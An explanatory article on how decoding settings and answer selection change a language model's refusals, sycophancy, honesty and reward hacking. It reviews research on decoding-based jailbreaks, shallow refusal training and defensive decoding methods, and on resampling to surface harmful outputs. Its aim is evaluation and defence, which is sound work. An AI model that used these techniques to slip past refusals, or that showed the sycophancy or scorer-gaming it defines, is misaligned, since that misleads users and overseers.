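# How decoding choices change a language model's honesty, refusals, sycophancy and reward hacking

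## How an answer is chosen from a model's probabilities

Given some text, a large language model assigns a probability to every small piece of text that could come next. A separate procedure, called decoding, uses these probabilities to produce the answer a user reads. Changing the decoding does not alter the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training, but it may change which requests the model refuses, which factual errors it makes, or how often it agrees with the user.

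A language model processes text as tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. In a worked example by Raschka (2026), the text "The capital of Germany is" becomes five token numbers. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the software converts the scores into probabilities, and one random draw returns the number 19846, which stands for "Berlin". Ten thousand draws at this step would give "Berlin" most of the time and other tokens occasionally. The software then appends "Berlin" to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Ordinary sampling doesn't remove a token once it is drawn, so an unlucky early draw stays in the text that every later step continues.

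At many steps, chance has little effect on which word comes next. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", which has one right continuation, whereas "The weather today was cold and" can be followed by either "grey" or "overcast", and a random number decides between them. Decoding has most of its effect at steps like the second, where more than one continuation fits.

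### Temperature and the cut-off rules

The raw scores are called logits. The standard way to turn them into probabilities is the softmax function, here with a temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The logit of token i is zᵢ, and the denominator sums over all tokens so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of only five tokens is given the text "The capital of Australia is". The logits in this example are invented.

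| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 | 86.5% | 63.6% | 42.9% |
| Sydney | 2 | 11.7% | 23.4% | 26.0% |
| Melbourne | 1 | 1.6% | 8.6% | 15.8% |
| Perth | 0 | 0.2% | 3.2% | 9.6% |
| Vienna | −1 | 0.03% | 1.2% | 5.8% |

Dividing the logits by the temperature T widens the gaps between them when T is below 1 and narrows the gaps when T is above 1, but it never changes their ranking. Canberra's logit is one point above Sydney's, which makes Canberra 2.7 times as likely at T = 1, 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5 and only 1.6 times as likely at T = 2. A wrong city comes up 36% of the time at T = 1, 14% at T = 0.5 and 57% at T = 2. Lowering the temperature reduces errors here only because the model ranks Canberra first. If the model had ranked Sydney first, a lower temperature would have made the mistake more frequent.

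A temperature of 0 would mean dividing by zero, so software instead takes the most probable token at every step. This is called greedy decoding, and in the example it gives Canberra every time. However, Google Cloud warns in its documentation for Gemini models with adjustable settings that output can still vary slightly at temperature 0. It also suggests raising the temperature to at least 0.1 if a model gets stuck producing endless text.

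At T = 1, Perth and Vienna together have only about a 4% chance of being drawn. But if every step of a 100-token answer had these probabilities, the chance of drawing at least one token from the bottom two would be about 99%. In real answers, the probability at each step is often far more concentrated on the likeliest tokens, but the small chances of drawing an unlikely one still add up over many steps. Several rules remove the unlikely tokens before the draw.

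Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With k = 2, Canberra gets 73% and Sydney 27%. A fixed k is a drawback because the model's probabilities may be spread over fifty reasonable words or concentrated on one.

Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, varies the number of tokens it keeps. It adds tokens from most to least probable until their total probability reaches p. With p = 0.9, Canberra and Sydney total only 87%, so it also keeps Melbourne, which brings the total to 96%. It then draws from the three cities, with their probabilities rescaled to about 67%, 24% and 9%.

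Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the most likely token's probability. With a fraction of 0.2, the threshold in the example is 12.7%, and only Canberra and Sydney meet it. If the most likely token had a probability of 95%, the threshold would be 19% and no other token could meet it. If the most likely token had only 10%, the threshold would fall to 2%, and many tokens could meet it.

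The effect of these rules depends on whether they are applied before or after temperature. Google Cloud describes applying top-k first, then top-p, then temperature. With p = 0.9 and T = 2, that order leaves three cities, and the high temperature evens out their odds. Applying temperature first flattens the distribution, so it takes four cities to reach 90%, and Perth returns with a 10% chance. Two experiments that both report "temperature 2, top-p 0.9" may therefore have sampled from different distributions.

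### Reshaping, searching and selecting

Temperature, top-k, nucleus and min-p sampling all adjust the model's probabilities at each step and then draw a token from the result. Beam search instead extends several partial texts at once and looks for a whole text with high total probability. Greedy decoding can be seen either as the limit of sampling as temperature approaches zero or as a beam search that keeps only one text. All of these methods use only the model's own probabilities.

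Selection uses an outside scorer in addition to the model's probabilities. A program draws several complete answers, the scorer rates them, and the program either returns the top one (best-of-n) or accepts and discards answers by a rule based on the score (rejection sampling). If the program draws enough answers, it can select a high-scoring one that the model would give only once in a thousand tries. Selection is therefore a form of optimization, and its results depend heavily on the scorer.

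The scorer is often a reward model, usually a language model retrained to output a number. People, or another model, compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Training adjusts the reward model until the gap between its two scores predicts those choices. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are the scores. This is the softmax with two options. If A scores one point higher than B, the probability is 73%, the same as Canberra's when top-k left only Canberra and Sydney. A reward model trained on such comparisons is also called a preference model.

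A reward model's score is the proxy reward. The true reward is the quality people actually want, such as a correct and useful answer. The two agree much of the time, but if raters tend to prefer long and confident answers, the reward model will give points for length and confidence whether or not the content is right. The true reward is hard to measure at scale, so experiments often use a stand-in, such as a larger reward model or a set of hidden tests, and call that the gold reward.

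It also helps to know how far a decoding method has moved the answers away from what the model would have produced unaided. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) · ln( q(y) / p(y) )

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y under the model's own distribution, q(y) is its probability after the reshaping or selection, and the sum runs over all possible answers. The result is the average, over answers drawn from q, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the method favors answers that the model rarely gives.

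In the Australian example, treating the city as the whole answer, top-k with k = 2 has a KL divergence of 0.14 nats from the model at T = 1, and greedy decoding has one of 0.45. A scorer that made the program return the wrong answer, Vienna, every time would raise it to 4.45. A large KL divergence indicates that the answers depend heavily on the rule or scorer that picked them. It doesn't measure their quality, and a rule that always returned a rare but brilliant answer could have an equally large divergence.

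### Four behaviours and how to score them

Honesty is the hardest of the four to define because it is easily confused with accuracy. An accurate answer matches the facts, while an honest answer matches what the model itself represents as true, as far as anyone can establish that. If a model has learned that Sydney is Australia's capital and answers "Sydney", it is inaccurate but honest. A model may be dishonest if it answers "Canberra" to a neutral question but "Sydney" when its instructions reward that answer.

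An experimenter can score accuracy by comparing a model's answers with an answer key. Scoring honesty requires first finding out what the model answers when nothing pushes it either way, then checking whether its statements under pressure contradict that answer. A high temperature can also make a model name Sydney as Australia's capital even though it gives Canberra the highest probability. That statement is false and contradicts the model's own best guess, but calling it a lie seems wrong because its only cause is a random draw. A benchmark that only compares answers with a key therefore measures accuracy, and a change in its score at a new temperature is weak evidence about honesty.

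A refusal is an answer that declines the request. Experimenters label each answer as a refusal or as compliance, either by searching for stock phrases or by using a classifier or another language model, and report the share of refusals. A high share is good on harmful requests and bad on harmless ones, so it is hard to interpret without knowing which prompts were used. Some refusals come from outside the model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Fable 5 runs safety classifiers on requests and during the response, and the API, the interface through which software calls the model, reports a refusal when a classifier declines. Decoding cannot affect a block that comes before the first token, and it can affect a later block only by changing the text that the classifier reads.

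Sycophancy means agreeing with or pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy. In one common test, an experimenter asks a question once neutrally and once with the user's mistaken opinion attached, and counts how often the answer shifts toward the opinion. In another, the user objects to a correct answer ("Are you sure?") and the experimenter counts how often the model retracts it. The experimenter needs the neutral version to rule out errors the model would have made anyway. The experimenter also needs to sample both versions repeatedly, because sampling alone can change an answer between two runs.

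Reward hacking means obtaining a high proxy reward without the quality it was meant to measure. The term more often refers to training, where a model learns to exploit its reward. Decoding involves no learning, but the model occasionally produces an answer that the scorer rates too highly, and the selection step picks it. The standard coding example is a program that returns the expected outputs for the visible tests and fails on every other input. Measuring reward hacking requires scoring the same answers with both the proxy reward and something closer to the true one, to see whether the first rises while the second stalls or drops.

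### Who sets the decoding today

For years, developers who paid for access to a commercial model could set the temperature and top-p with each request. They can no longer do this with most of the strongest models.

Anthropic has gradually restricted which sampling settings developers can change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, from autumn 2025, accept a temperature or a top-p value but not both, according to Anthropic's migration guide for those models. Claude Opus 4.7, launched on April 16, 2026, and Opus 5 return an error if a request sets temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value, according to Anthropic's guide for developers moving to Opus 5. Anthropic gave the same rule for Opus 4.8 in May and Sonnet 5 in June, and warned in October that the three settings "can" cause an error on the small Haiku 5.5. In its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Anthropic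 tells developers to omit all three settings for these models, its newest, released on November 9. Some older models apparently still accept them, since Anthropic cautions that the text watermark on Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and others may be unreliable when a user changes the settings.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove temperature and top-p unless reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers, is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that level, so their users cannot adjust sampling, while GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna still allow it with reasoning off. The previous generation had a similar restriction, according to a developer in the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* who quoted an error message that permitted only the default temperature of 1.

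Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept requests with these settings but ignore them, according to a blog post by the developer Schmalbach, who cites Google's migration guide. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, also ignores the three settings for Claude Opus 4.7. Ignoring the settings without warning is worse for research than returning an error. Someone who runs a test at five temperatures will then get five samples from the same distribution, and may well conclude that temperature makes no difference.

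Users of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, can choose every decoding setting. If a user leaves a setting unspecified, the serving software that Modular documents uses a default from the model's configuration or from the software itself, so the developer's preference can still apply. Two people who keep the defaults on different models may therefore use different temperatures.

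None of the providers' limits, including those on temperature, stops a user from sending the same prompt a hundred times and keeping the answer that some scorer rates highest. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, so a hundred answers of 1,000 tokens each, including thinking, cost about $4 plus the price of the input.

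## Temperature, nucleus sampling and refusals

Suppose a model answering a harmful request can begin with only two tokens, "Sorry" with a probability of 98% or "Sure" with a probability of 2%. "Sorry" is 49 times as likely. Dividing the logits by the temperature T raises this ratio to the power 1/T. At T = 2, the ratio falls to √49, or 7, and the model samples "Sure" one time in eight. At T = 0.5, it rises to 49², or 2,401, and the model samples "Sure" about once in 2,400 draws.

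When the software applies temperature before nucleus sampling (top-p), p = 0.95 removes "Sure" at T = 1, because "Sorry" alone reaches 95%. At T = 2, "Sorry" has only 87.5%, so the nucleus also includes "Sure". Google Cloud documents the opposite order for Gemini. In that order, top-p removes "Sure" first, so the model can't sample it at any temperature.

| Temperature | "Sure" with no cut-off | "Sure" with temperature, then top-p 0.95 | "Sure" with top-p 0.95, then temperature |
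|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 0% |

When temperature is applied before nucleus sampling, the change is also abrupt. The probability of "Sure" stays at zero until T reaches about 1.32, where the probability of "Sorry" drops below 95%, and then it jumps to 5%. A developer who tests only at T = 1 would see no compliance and might wrongly conclude that they could safely raise the temperature a lot.

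Real models can begin a refusal in many ways, and an answer that begins with "Sure" can still become a refusal. The example is therefore a good guide only if the first token or two determine whether the model refuses.

### Why the first few tokens matter so much

Temperature and nucleus sampling often affect whether a model refuses, seemingly because of how developers train models to refuse. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave two safety-trained models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

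The researchers then forced the base versions of these models, which had no safety training, to begin their answers with a refusal phrase. Without a forced opening, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. The share fell to 16.4% when answers began with "I cannot" and to 2.1% when they began with "I apologize, but I cannot". A base model has already learned that text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one. Safety training can therefore make a model look much safer by changing little more than its opening words.

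To check whether training does this, Qi and colleagues fed harmful answers to a safety-trained model and its base version, and measured the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities at each position. The divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer, where the safety-trained model's probabilities were fairly close to the base model's.

They trace this to the training data. People who write example answers don't naturally write ones that start helping with a crime and then stop. Reinforcement learning, which scores a model on answers it generated itself, has the same gap, because a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces the middle of a harmful answer and so is almost never penalized for one.

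A model that has begun a harmful answer may still contain the information needed to stop. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signs of recognizing harm become clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. But the experimenters could read these signs well only by inserting the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. The signal was much weaker in the words of the answer itself.

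If refusals are sensitive to decoding because training is shallow, deeper training should make them less sensitive. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples, many of which began harmfully and then switched to a refusal, mixed with ordinary instructions. In a test that samples answers under varied decoding settings, the success rate of harmful requests fell after fine-tuning from 54.9% to 11.3% on one set of prompts and from 84.3% to 1.0% on another. General ability hardly changed, with the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, going from 46.3 to 46.6.

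This is good evidence for the explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of depth. About half of the safety examples were plain refusals from the first token, so the fine-tuning may also have made the model more likely to begin with a refusal.

The problem persists with newer training methods. According to *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), direct preference optimization, a common method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, still has most of its effect near the start of a response. Training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100, averaged over three models.

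### How many refusals survive a high temperature

Researchers have studied decoding as a safety problem since at least 2024, when Huang, Gupta and colleagues found in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* that changing only the decoding settings could undo the safety training of many open-weight models of the time. Recent models are much more resistant to this.

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters: three Qwen models, three Gemma 4 models and Llama-3.1-8B. It used 2,650 prompts from three benchmarks. A model should refuse 1,300 of them and answer the other 1,350, which are harmless, though many were written to look suspicious.

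The experimenters first ran each model with greedy decoding and noted which prompts it refused. They then sampled ten answers to every prompt at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2, and counted how many of the initial refusals were still refusals. Three classifier models voted on whether each answer was a refusal. Incoherent answers didn't count as refusals, whatever the vote.

At T = 2, the models kept on average 91.9% of the refusals they gave under greedy decoding, ranging from 84.0% for Qwen3.8-27B on the WildJailbreak benchmark to 97.9% for Gemma-4-12B on JailbreakBench. The same average was 96.8% at T = 1 and 95.1% at T = 1.5. Switching from greedy decoding to sampling at T = 1 therefore accounts for about 3.2 of the 8.1 points lost at T = 2, and raising the temperature accounts for the rest. These averages are over single answers. When each refused prompt was tried ten times at T = 2, between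 14.5% and 38.2% of them, depending on the model, got a coherent non-refusal at least once.

Compliance in the two-token example rises sixfold between T = 1 and T = 2, while the losses in the experiment rose about two and a half times. One reason for the gap is that a model can drop its usual opening and still refuse. On JailbreakBench prompts that Qwen2.5 refused in standard wording under greedy decoding, 43% of the samples at T = 2 departed from that wording within four tokens. About half of these used another known refusal phrase.

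Over a larger set of 1,019 harmful prompts that Qwen2.5 refused greedily, the outcomes of sampling were as follows.

| Outcome for Qwen2.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal with a standard opening | 72.5% | 61.7% | 47.3% |
| Refusal in other words | 23.1% | 32.2% | 45.2% |
| Coherent non-refusal | 4.3% | 5.6% | 6.2% |
| Incoherent or unclassifiable | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

Standard refusals fell by 25 points, but coherent non-refusals rose by only 2. The model instead gave answers such as "I'm here to provide helpful and legal advice", followed by a warning that burglary is illegal. An evaluator who searched for stock phrases would have reported a large drop in refusals, when mostly their wording had changed.

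Whether a model will refuse is apparently predictable before it has written a word. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activations at the last token of the prompt. Given a random prompt that the model would refuse under greedy decoding and a random one that it would answer, the classifier gave the refused prompt a higher refusal score more than 99% of the time. This fits poorly with the idea that one unlucky token decides whether the model refuses. The first tokens matter a great deal, but for a clearly harmful prompt many different first tokens lead to a refusal.

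The true losses may be slightly larger than the reported ones. Three of the researchers labeled 50 answers by hand. They agreed with all 25 that had been classified as non-refusals, but at least two of the three thought that 5 of the 25 classified as refusals were not refusals. Unusual refusals are the hardest to judge, and high temperatures produce more of them. Fifty answers are too few to quantify the error.

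### Compliance and incoherent text

High temperatures also produce nonsense, which is neither refusal nor compliance. The two-token example can't show this because it has no other tokens. Suppose "Sorry" has a probability of 98%, "Sure" has 1.5%, and 50,000 irrelevant tokens share the remaining 0.5%. At T = 2 with no cut-off, the chance of "Sorry" falls to about 6% and that of "Sure" to 0.7%, so both refusal and compliance are rarer than at T = 1. The other 93% goes to the irrelevant tokens, because each gains very little but there are 50,000 of them.

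A top-p of 0.9 applied after temperature wouldn't help much here, because the nucleus would still have to include tens of thousands of irrelevant tokens to reach 90%. Top-k with k = 20 would keep only 18 irrelevant tokens, and the model would output "Sorry" 89% of the time and "Sure" 11%.

Howard and colleagues ran into this problem with Llama-3.1, which defaults to top-p 0.9 with no top-k. In a pilot, 70.5% of its answers were incoherent at T = 1.5 and 99.97% at T = 2, so they switched it to p-less sampling, which adapts its cut-off to how spread out the probabilities are. They kept the default settings for the Qwen and Gemma models, all of which include a top-k of 20 or 64. The average of 91.9% therefore reflects high temperature combined with a cut-off that keeps the text readable, rather than temperature alone.

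Even with these cut-offs, models sometimes failed to refuse because their answers were incoherent. Incoherent answers made up as much as 7.2% of Qwen3.8's samples on one group of WildJailbreak prompts, so part of that model's poor result does not come from complying with harmful requests.

A coherent non-refusal may be harmless. Under greedy decoding, the models refused some harmless prompts, and answering one of those at T = 2 counts as a lost refusal even though it serves the user better. For prompts that a model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, only 0.7% to 1.4% of the samples at T = 2 were harmful.

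### Refusals that sampling adds

Howard and colleagues selected prompts that the model refused under greedy decoding, so the refusal rate started at 100% and could only fall. The 91.9% preservation figure therefore leaves out any refusals gained on prompts that the model answered under greedy decoding. Determining whether a high temperature makes a model less cautious overall requires counting both gains and losses.

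Counts derived from the published results show that Qwen2.5 refused 1,019 of 1,300 harmful prompts under greedy decoding. One round of sampling at T = 2 lost about 75 of these refusals, 63 to coherent non-refusals and 12 to incoherent or unclassifiable text. But total refusals fell by only about 35, to about 984, so the model must have newly refused about 40 of the 281 prompts it had answered under greedy decoding, or roughly one in seven. The loss measured on the originally refused prompts was therefore about twice the net loss.

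Across all seven models and three benchmarks, the refusal rate on harmful prompts was lower at T = 2 than under greedy decoding in 18 of 21 comparisons, equal in one and higher in two. The average drop was 3.0 percentage points, so the 8.1-point drop among prompts refused under greedy decoding overstates how much high temperature reduces refusals overall.

Sampling also had mixed effects on harmless prompts. The share that the models answered coherently rose in 11 comparisons and fell in 10. Qwen3.8, which sampling made too lax on some prompts, became too strict on others. It had the largest fall, from 94.4% to 82.8%, on XSTest, a benchmark with harmless questions that sound dangerous. At most 7.2% of the answers in any group were incoherent, so the model must have refused at least 10% of these questions with sampling, compared with at most 5.6% under greedy decoding.

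The preservation figure is the right one for a developer who worries about a single very dangerous request, because a new refusal elsewhere does not make up for a lost one. The net figure is fairer for judging the claim that high temperature weakens a model's safety in general.

### Temperature compared with top-p and top-k

All of these tests ran with reasoning switched off or on models without it. A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought first, so its answer begins only after many random draws. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* that one small DeepSeek model failed to refuse 79.6% of harmful WildJailbreak prompts with reasoning on and 24.8% with it off.

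PreSafe trains a model to decide whether to refuse before it begins to reason. In two models trained this way, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, raising the temperature, top-p or top-k led to more failures to refuse, and temperature had the largest effect. On WildJailbreak, failures rose steeply in both models once the temperature passed 0.8. Safety also declined at very high values of top-p or top-k.

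The two-token example suggests why. At 0.6, the normal temperature in these experiments, "Sure" has a probability of only 0.15%, so loosening top-p from 0.95 to 1 can add at most 0.15 percentage points of compliance. Raising the temperature to 2 while keeping top-p at 0.95 adds 12.5 points. Loosening top-p can only restore tokens in the tail, which holds little probability at low temperatures. This explanation assumes that Chen and colleagues held the other settings at their normal values while they varied one.

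The top-p cutoff could also explain the steep rise. When temperature is applied first and top-p is 0.95, a complying token with a 9% chance at T = 1 is excluded at low temperatures and becomes available again at about T = 0.8. Many WildJailbreak prompts may have complying tokens with about that probability. But two models that went through the same training are weak evidence for a general rule, and 0.8 may not be a safe limit for other models.

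### Decoding rules that protect refusals

If greedy decoding refuses more reliably, a developer could use it for everything, but then every answer would lose the variety that high temperatures provide. Howard and colleagues instead use a short greedy test to decide how to answer each prompt. Their method, refusal-gated decoding, works as follows:

1. The software processes the prompt once and stores the result, so that it can start an answer from the same point twice.
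2. It generates an answer greedily, one token at a time, and compares the text so far with a list of known refusal openings. "I" passes because it could become "I cannot". "Here" fails.
3. If the text stops matching within the first three tokens, the software throws it away, returns to the prompt and samples a fresh answer at the high temperature.
4. If the text still matches after three tokens, greedy decoding continues. The software returns the finished greedy refusal, or goes back and samples if the text stops matching later.

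The software discards the test tokens, so every prompt that fails the refusal test gets an answer sampled from the same distribution as it would without the test.

At T = 2 this method kept 98.3% of the refusals the model gave under greedy decoding, compared with 91.9% under ordinary sampling. It still used ordinary high-temperature sampling for at least 98.1% of the prompts the model had answered under greedy decoding, and it lengthened the median wait for those prompts by 2.2% to 4.3%. Generating a full greedy answer first would preserve refusals equally well but nearly double the wait. A variant detects refusals from the model's internal activations when the signal is clear, which cuts the extra time to 0.5% or less.

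Most of the remaining failures come from refusals that don't sound like refusals at first. The list missed 20% of Qwen2.5's greedy refusals, many of which opened by changing the subject or criticizing the request. About a fifth of the missed refusals became non-refusals under sampling.

The method also preserves the mistakes a model makes under greedy decoding. The software samples a response as usual if the model greedily answers a harmful prompt, and it returns the same refusal every time if the model greedily refuses a harmless one. On the harmless JailbreakBench prompts, Gemma-4-E4B answered 76.6% under ordinary sampling and 68.5% with the gate. On harmful prompts, gated models refused up to 2.7 percentage points more than under greedy decoding, as one would expect if the gate keeps the greedy refusals and sampling adds new ones.

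*SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead changes the probabilities of the first tokens directly, to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The researchers observed that even when a jailbreak succeeds, refusing words such as "Sorry" are still among the more probable first tokens, so their method raises the probabilities of those words.

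They first fine-tune a copy of the model on its own refusals of 36 harmful requests, which gives a more cautious "expert". At each of the first few steps, the software considers only tokens that both models rank highly, and gives each token x a new weight:

P(x) = p(x) + α · (p′(x) − p(x))

Here p is the original model's probability, p′ is the expert's, and α sets the strength. The software then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Suppose the original model gives "Sure" 90% and "Sorry" 10%, and the expert gives them 70% and 30%. With α = 3, the formula triples this 20-point shift, so "Sure" drops to 30% and "Sorry" rises to 70%, even though the expert itself still gives "Sure" the higher probability. Ordinary decoding takes over after the first few tokens, because steering the entire answer would be slow and would make the model too cautious with harmless requests.

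SafeDecoding can create refusals that the original model would not have given, while refusal-gated decoding only keeps existing ones. Howard and colleagues compared the two on Llama-3.1 at T = 2, steering the first two tokens:

| Share of prompts | SafeDecoding | Refusal-gated decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful WildJailbreak prompts refused | 93.4% | 75.7% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak prompts answered | 70.9% | 91.9% |
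| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 56.2% | 86.5% |
| Harmless JailbreakBench prompts answered | 33.9% | 86.4% |

SafeDecoding blocked more harmful requests, but it also made the model refuse two thirds of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to SafeDecoding because the available expert model was a version of the older Llama 3, not Llama 3.1.

In *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025) used the same formula to steer a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with a 1.1-billion-parameter expert. Strong steering (a high α) badly hurt the large model's scores on school mathematics, and weak steering (a low α) added too little safety. Their method therefore tracks how often the expert's proposed tokens are accepted into the combined output. While this rate is high, the method favors the large model's own choices. When it drops, as it tends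 to on harmful requests, the method also allows tokens that only the expert ranks highly, so a refusal can appear even if the large model gives it a very low probability.

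## What a single sample tells an evaluator

When a model samples its answers, its failure rate on a prompt is the probability that it gives a harmful answer. In the two-token example, "Sure" had a probability of 2% at T = 1. An evaluator who draws one answer has a 98% chance of seeing a refusal, and can't tell from that refusal whether the model ever complies.

If the failure rate is p and the samples are independent, the chance that k samples are all harmless is (1 − p)^k. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore:

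1 − (1 − p)^k

| Failure rate on the prompt | 1 sample | 3 samples | 10 samples | 100 samples | 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 65% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 9.6% | 63% | >99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |

Ten harmless answers in a row are weak evidence of safety, because a model that fails 26% of the time on a prompt would still produce such a run about once in 20 tries. A model that fails 3% of the time would produce 100 harmless answers in a row about as often. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that the chance of getting a harmful answer rose with repeated attempts in five open-weight models.

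The formula assumes the samples are independent, which may not be quite true. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, uses the same model of repeated trials but warns that server conditions can make successive answers resemble each other. An evaluator would then have less evidence than the same number of independent samples would provide.

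### Different risks behind the same average

Safety benchmarks usually report an average over many prompts. Suppose one model fails 1% of the time on each of 100 prompts, while another fails half the time on two prompts and never on the other 98. Both have a mean failure rate of 1%, so an evaluator who draws one sample per prompt should expect one failure from either. With ten samples per prompt, the first model fails at least once on about 9.6% of the prompts and the second on about 2%. With 100 samples per prompt, the first figure rises to about 63% and the second stays at about 2%.

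The developer of the second model can find the two bad prompts and work on them. The first model has no particular prompt to fix, and anyone who uses it enough will eventually see a failure.

The spread of failure rates across prompts also determines how quickly new failures appear. If every prompt had a failure rate of 50%, only 0.1% of prompts would produce no failure in ten samples. If the rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the average would still be 50%, but 9% of prompts would produce no failure. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves the general result for models that make repeated attempts at problems. The chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially on any one problem, but the average of that chance over a benchmark can shrink much more slowly, depending on how many problems have success rates close to zero. An evaluator who puts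 the average failure rate into the k-sample formula will therefore usually predict too many failing prompts.

One sample per prompt estimates a model's mean failure rate correctly on average. If an evaluator can collect 1,000 answers, asking 1,000 different prompts once gives a more precise mean than asking 100 prompts ten times, because prompts differ so much from one another. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) concludes that three or fewer samples underestimate the risk of failure, even with cautious decoding settings. This is true of the chance that a prompt will fail at some point in repeated use, but not of the mean failure rate. Repeated sampling is worthwhile when the evaluator cares about a particular prompt or about the worst ones.

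### Refusals that change from one sample to the next

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measures how often a model's decision to refuse or comply changes when only the sampling changes. The October 2026 version covers four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered 876 harmful prompts 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled all 70,080 answers as refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

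Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts received more than one label. This flip rate depends heavily on the number of answers per prompt. If each answer to a prompt has a 5% chance of getting an unusual label, 20 answers will include at least one such label 64% of the time, but five answers only 23% of the time. With five answers per prompt at a single temperature, the average flip rate was 7.8% at T = 0 and 19.4% at T = 1. Larsen's stability index, on which 1 means the label never changes, fell from 0.977 to 0.942.

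Compliance was lowest at T = 1, at 3.0%, even though responses were less stable there. Sampling both adds and removes refusals, as it did in Howard and colleagues' experiment.

The instability clustered in requests for copyrighted text. A model can respond to a request for song lyrics with a summary, a few lines or the whole song, so these prompts probably leave more room for partial compliance than most. The flip rate is therefore a poor estimate of how many dangerous requests sometimes succeed.

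Larsen's results on scoring support the same conclusion. For Llama 3.1 8B, the flip rate was 24.9% with three labels. It fell to 17.8% when partial compliance counted as compliance and to 11.4% when it counted as refusal. Therefore, more than half of the prompts that flipped with three labels never got an answer the judge labeled fully compliant.

The judge adds variation of its own. Llama 3.1 70B also labeled the answers of two of the models, and agreed with Claude on 89.1% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.62. The most common disagreement was over answers that Llama labeled refusals and Claude labeled partial compliance. When Larsen kept only the answers on which both judges agreed, the flip rate fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen points out that some of this drop reflects real instability, because a model whose behavior varies will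 also produce borderline answers, which this filter removes.

Comparing the judge's labels for identical answers is a cleaner check. Qwen 2.5 gave the same answer in all five runs at T = 0 for 154 prompts, but Claude, the judge, still gave mixed labels to 9 of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened with only 1 of 643 prompts. Claude ran at its default temperature of 1, so its labels were also sampled.

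Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found a similar gap between stability and average safety in a larger experiment. They tested nine models at three levels of numerical precision and six temperatures from 0 to 1. The experiment covered 161 configurations and about 322,000 answers, with six judge models. At T = 1, decision instability reached 53.0% among the more vulnerable models, even when the average attack success rate (the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer) changed only modestly.

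A benchmark average can be fairly trustworthy even when the label on any single prompt is not, because half the decisions can be unstable while the average hardly moves. Suppose a model under greedy decoding complies with 20 of 100 prompts and refuses the other 80. At T = 1, it complies half the time with each of 40 prompts and never with the other 60. The average compliance rate is 20% in both cases, but at T = 1 the outcome is unpredictable for 40 of the prompts.

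### How many samples are enough

Larsen also tested how often a few samples give the same label as a larger set. For Llama 3.1 8B, agreement with the majority label of five answers at the same temperature was as follows:

| Temperature | One sample | Three samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

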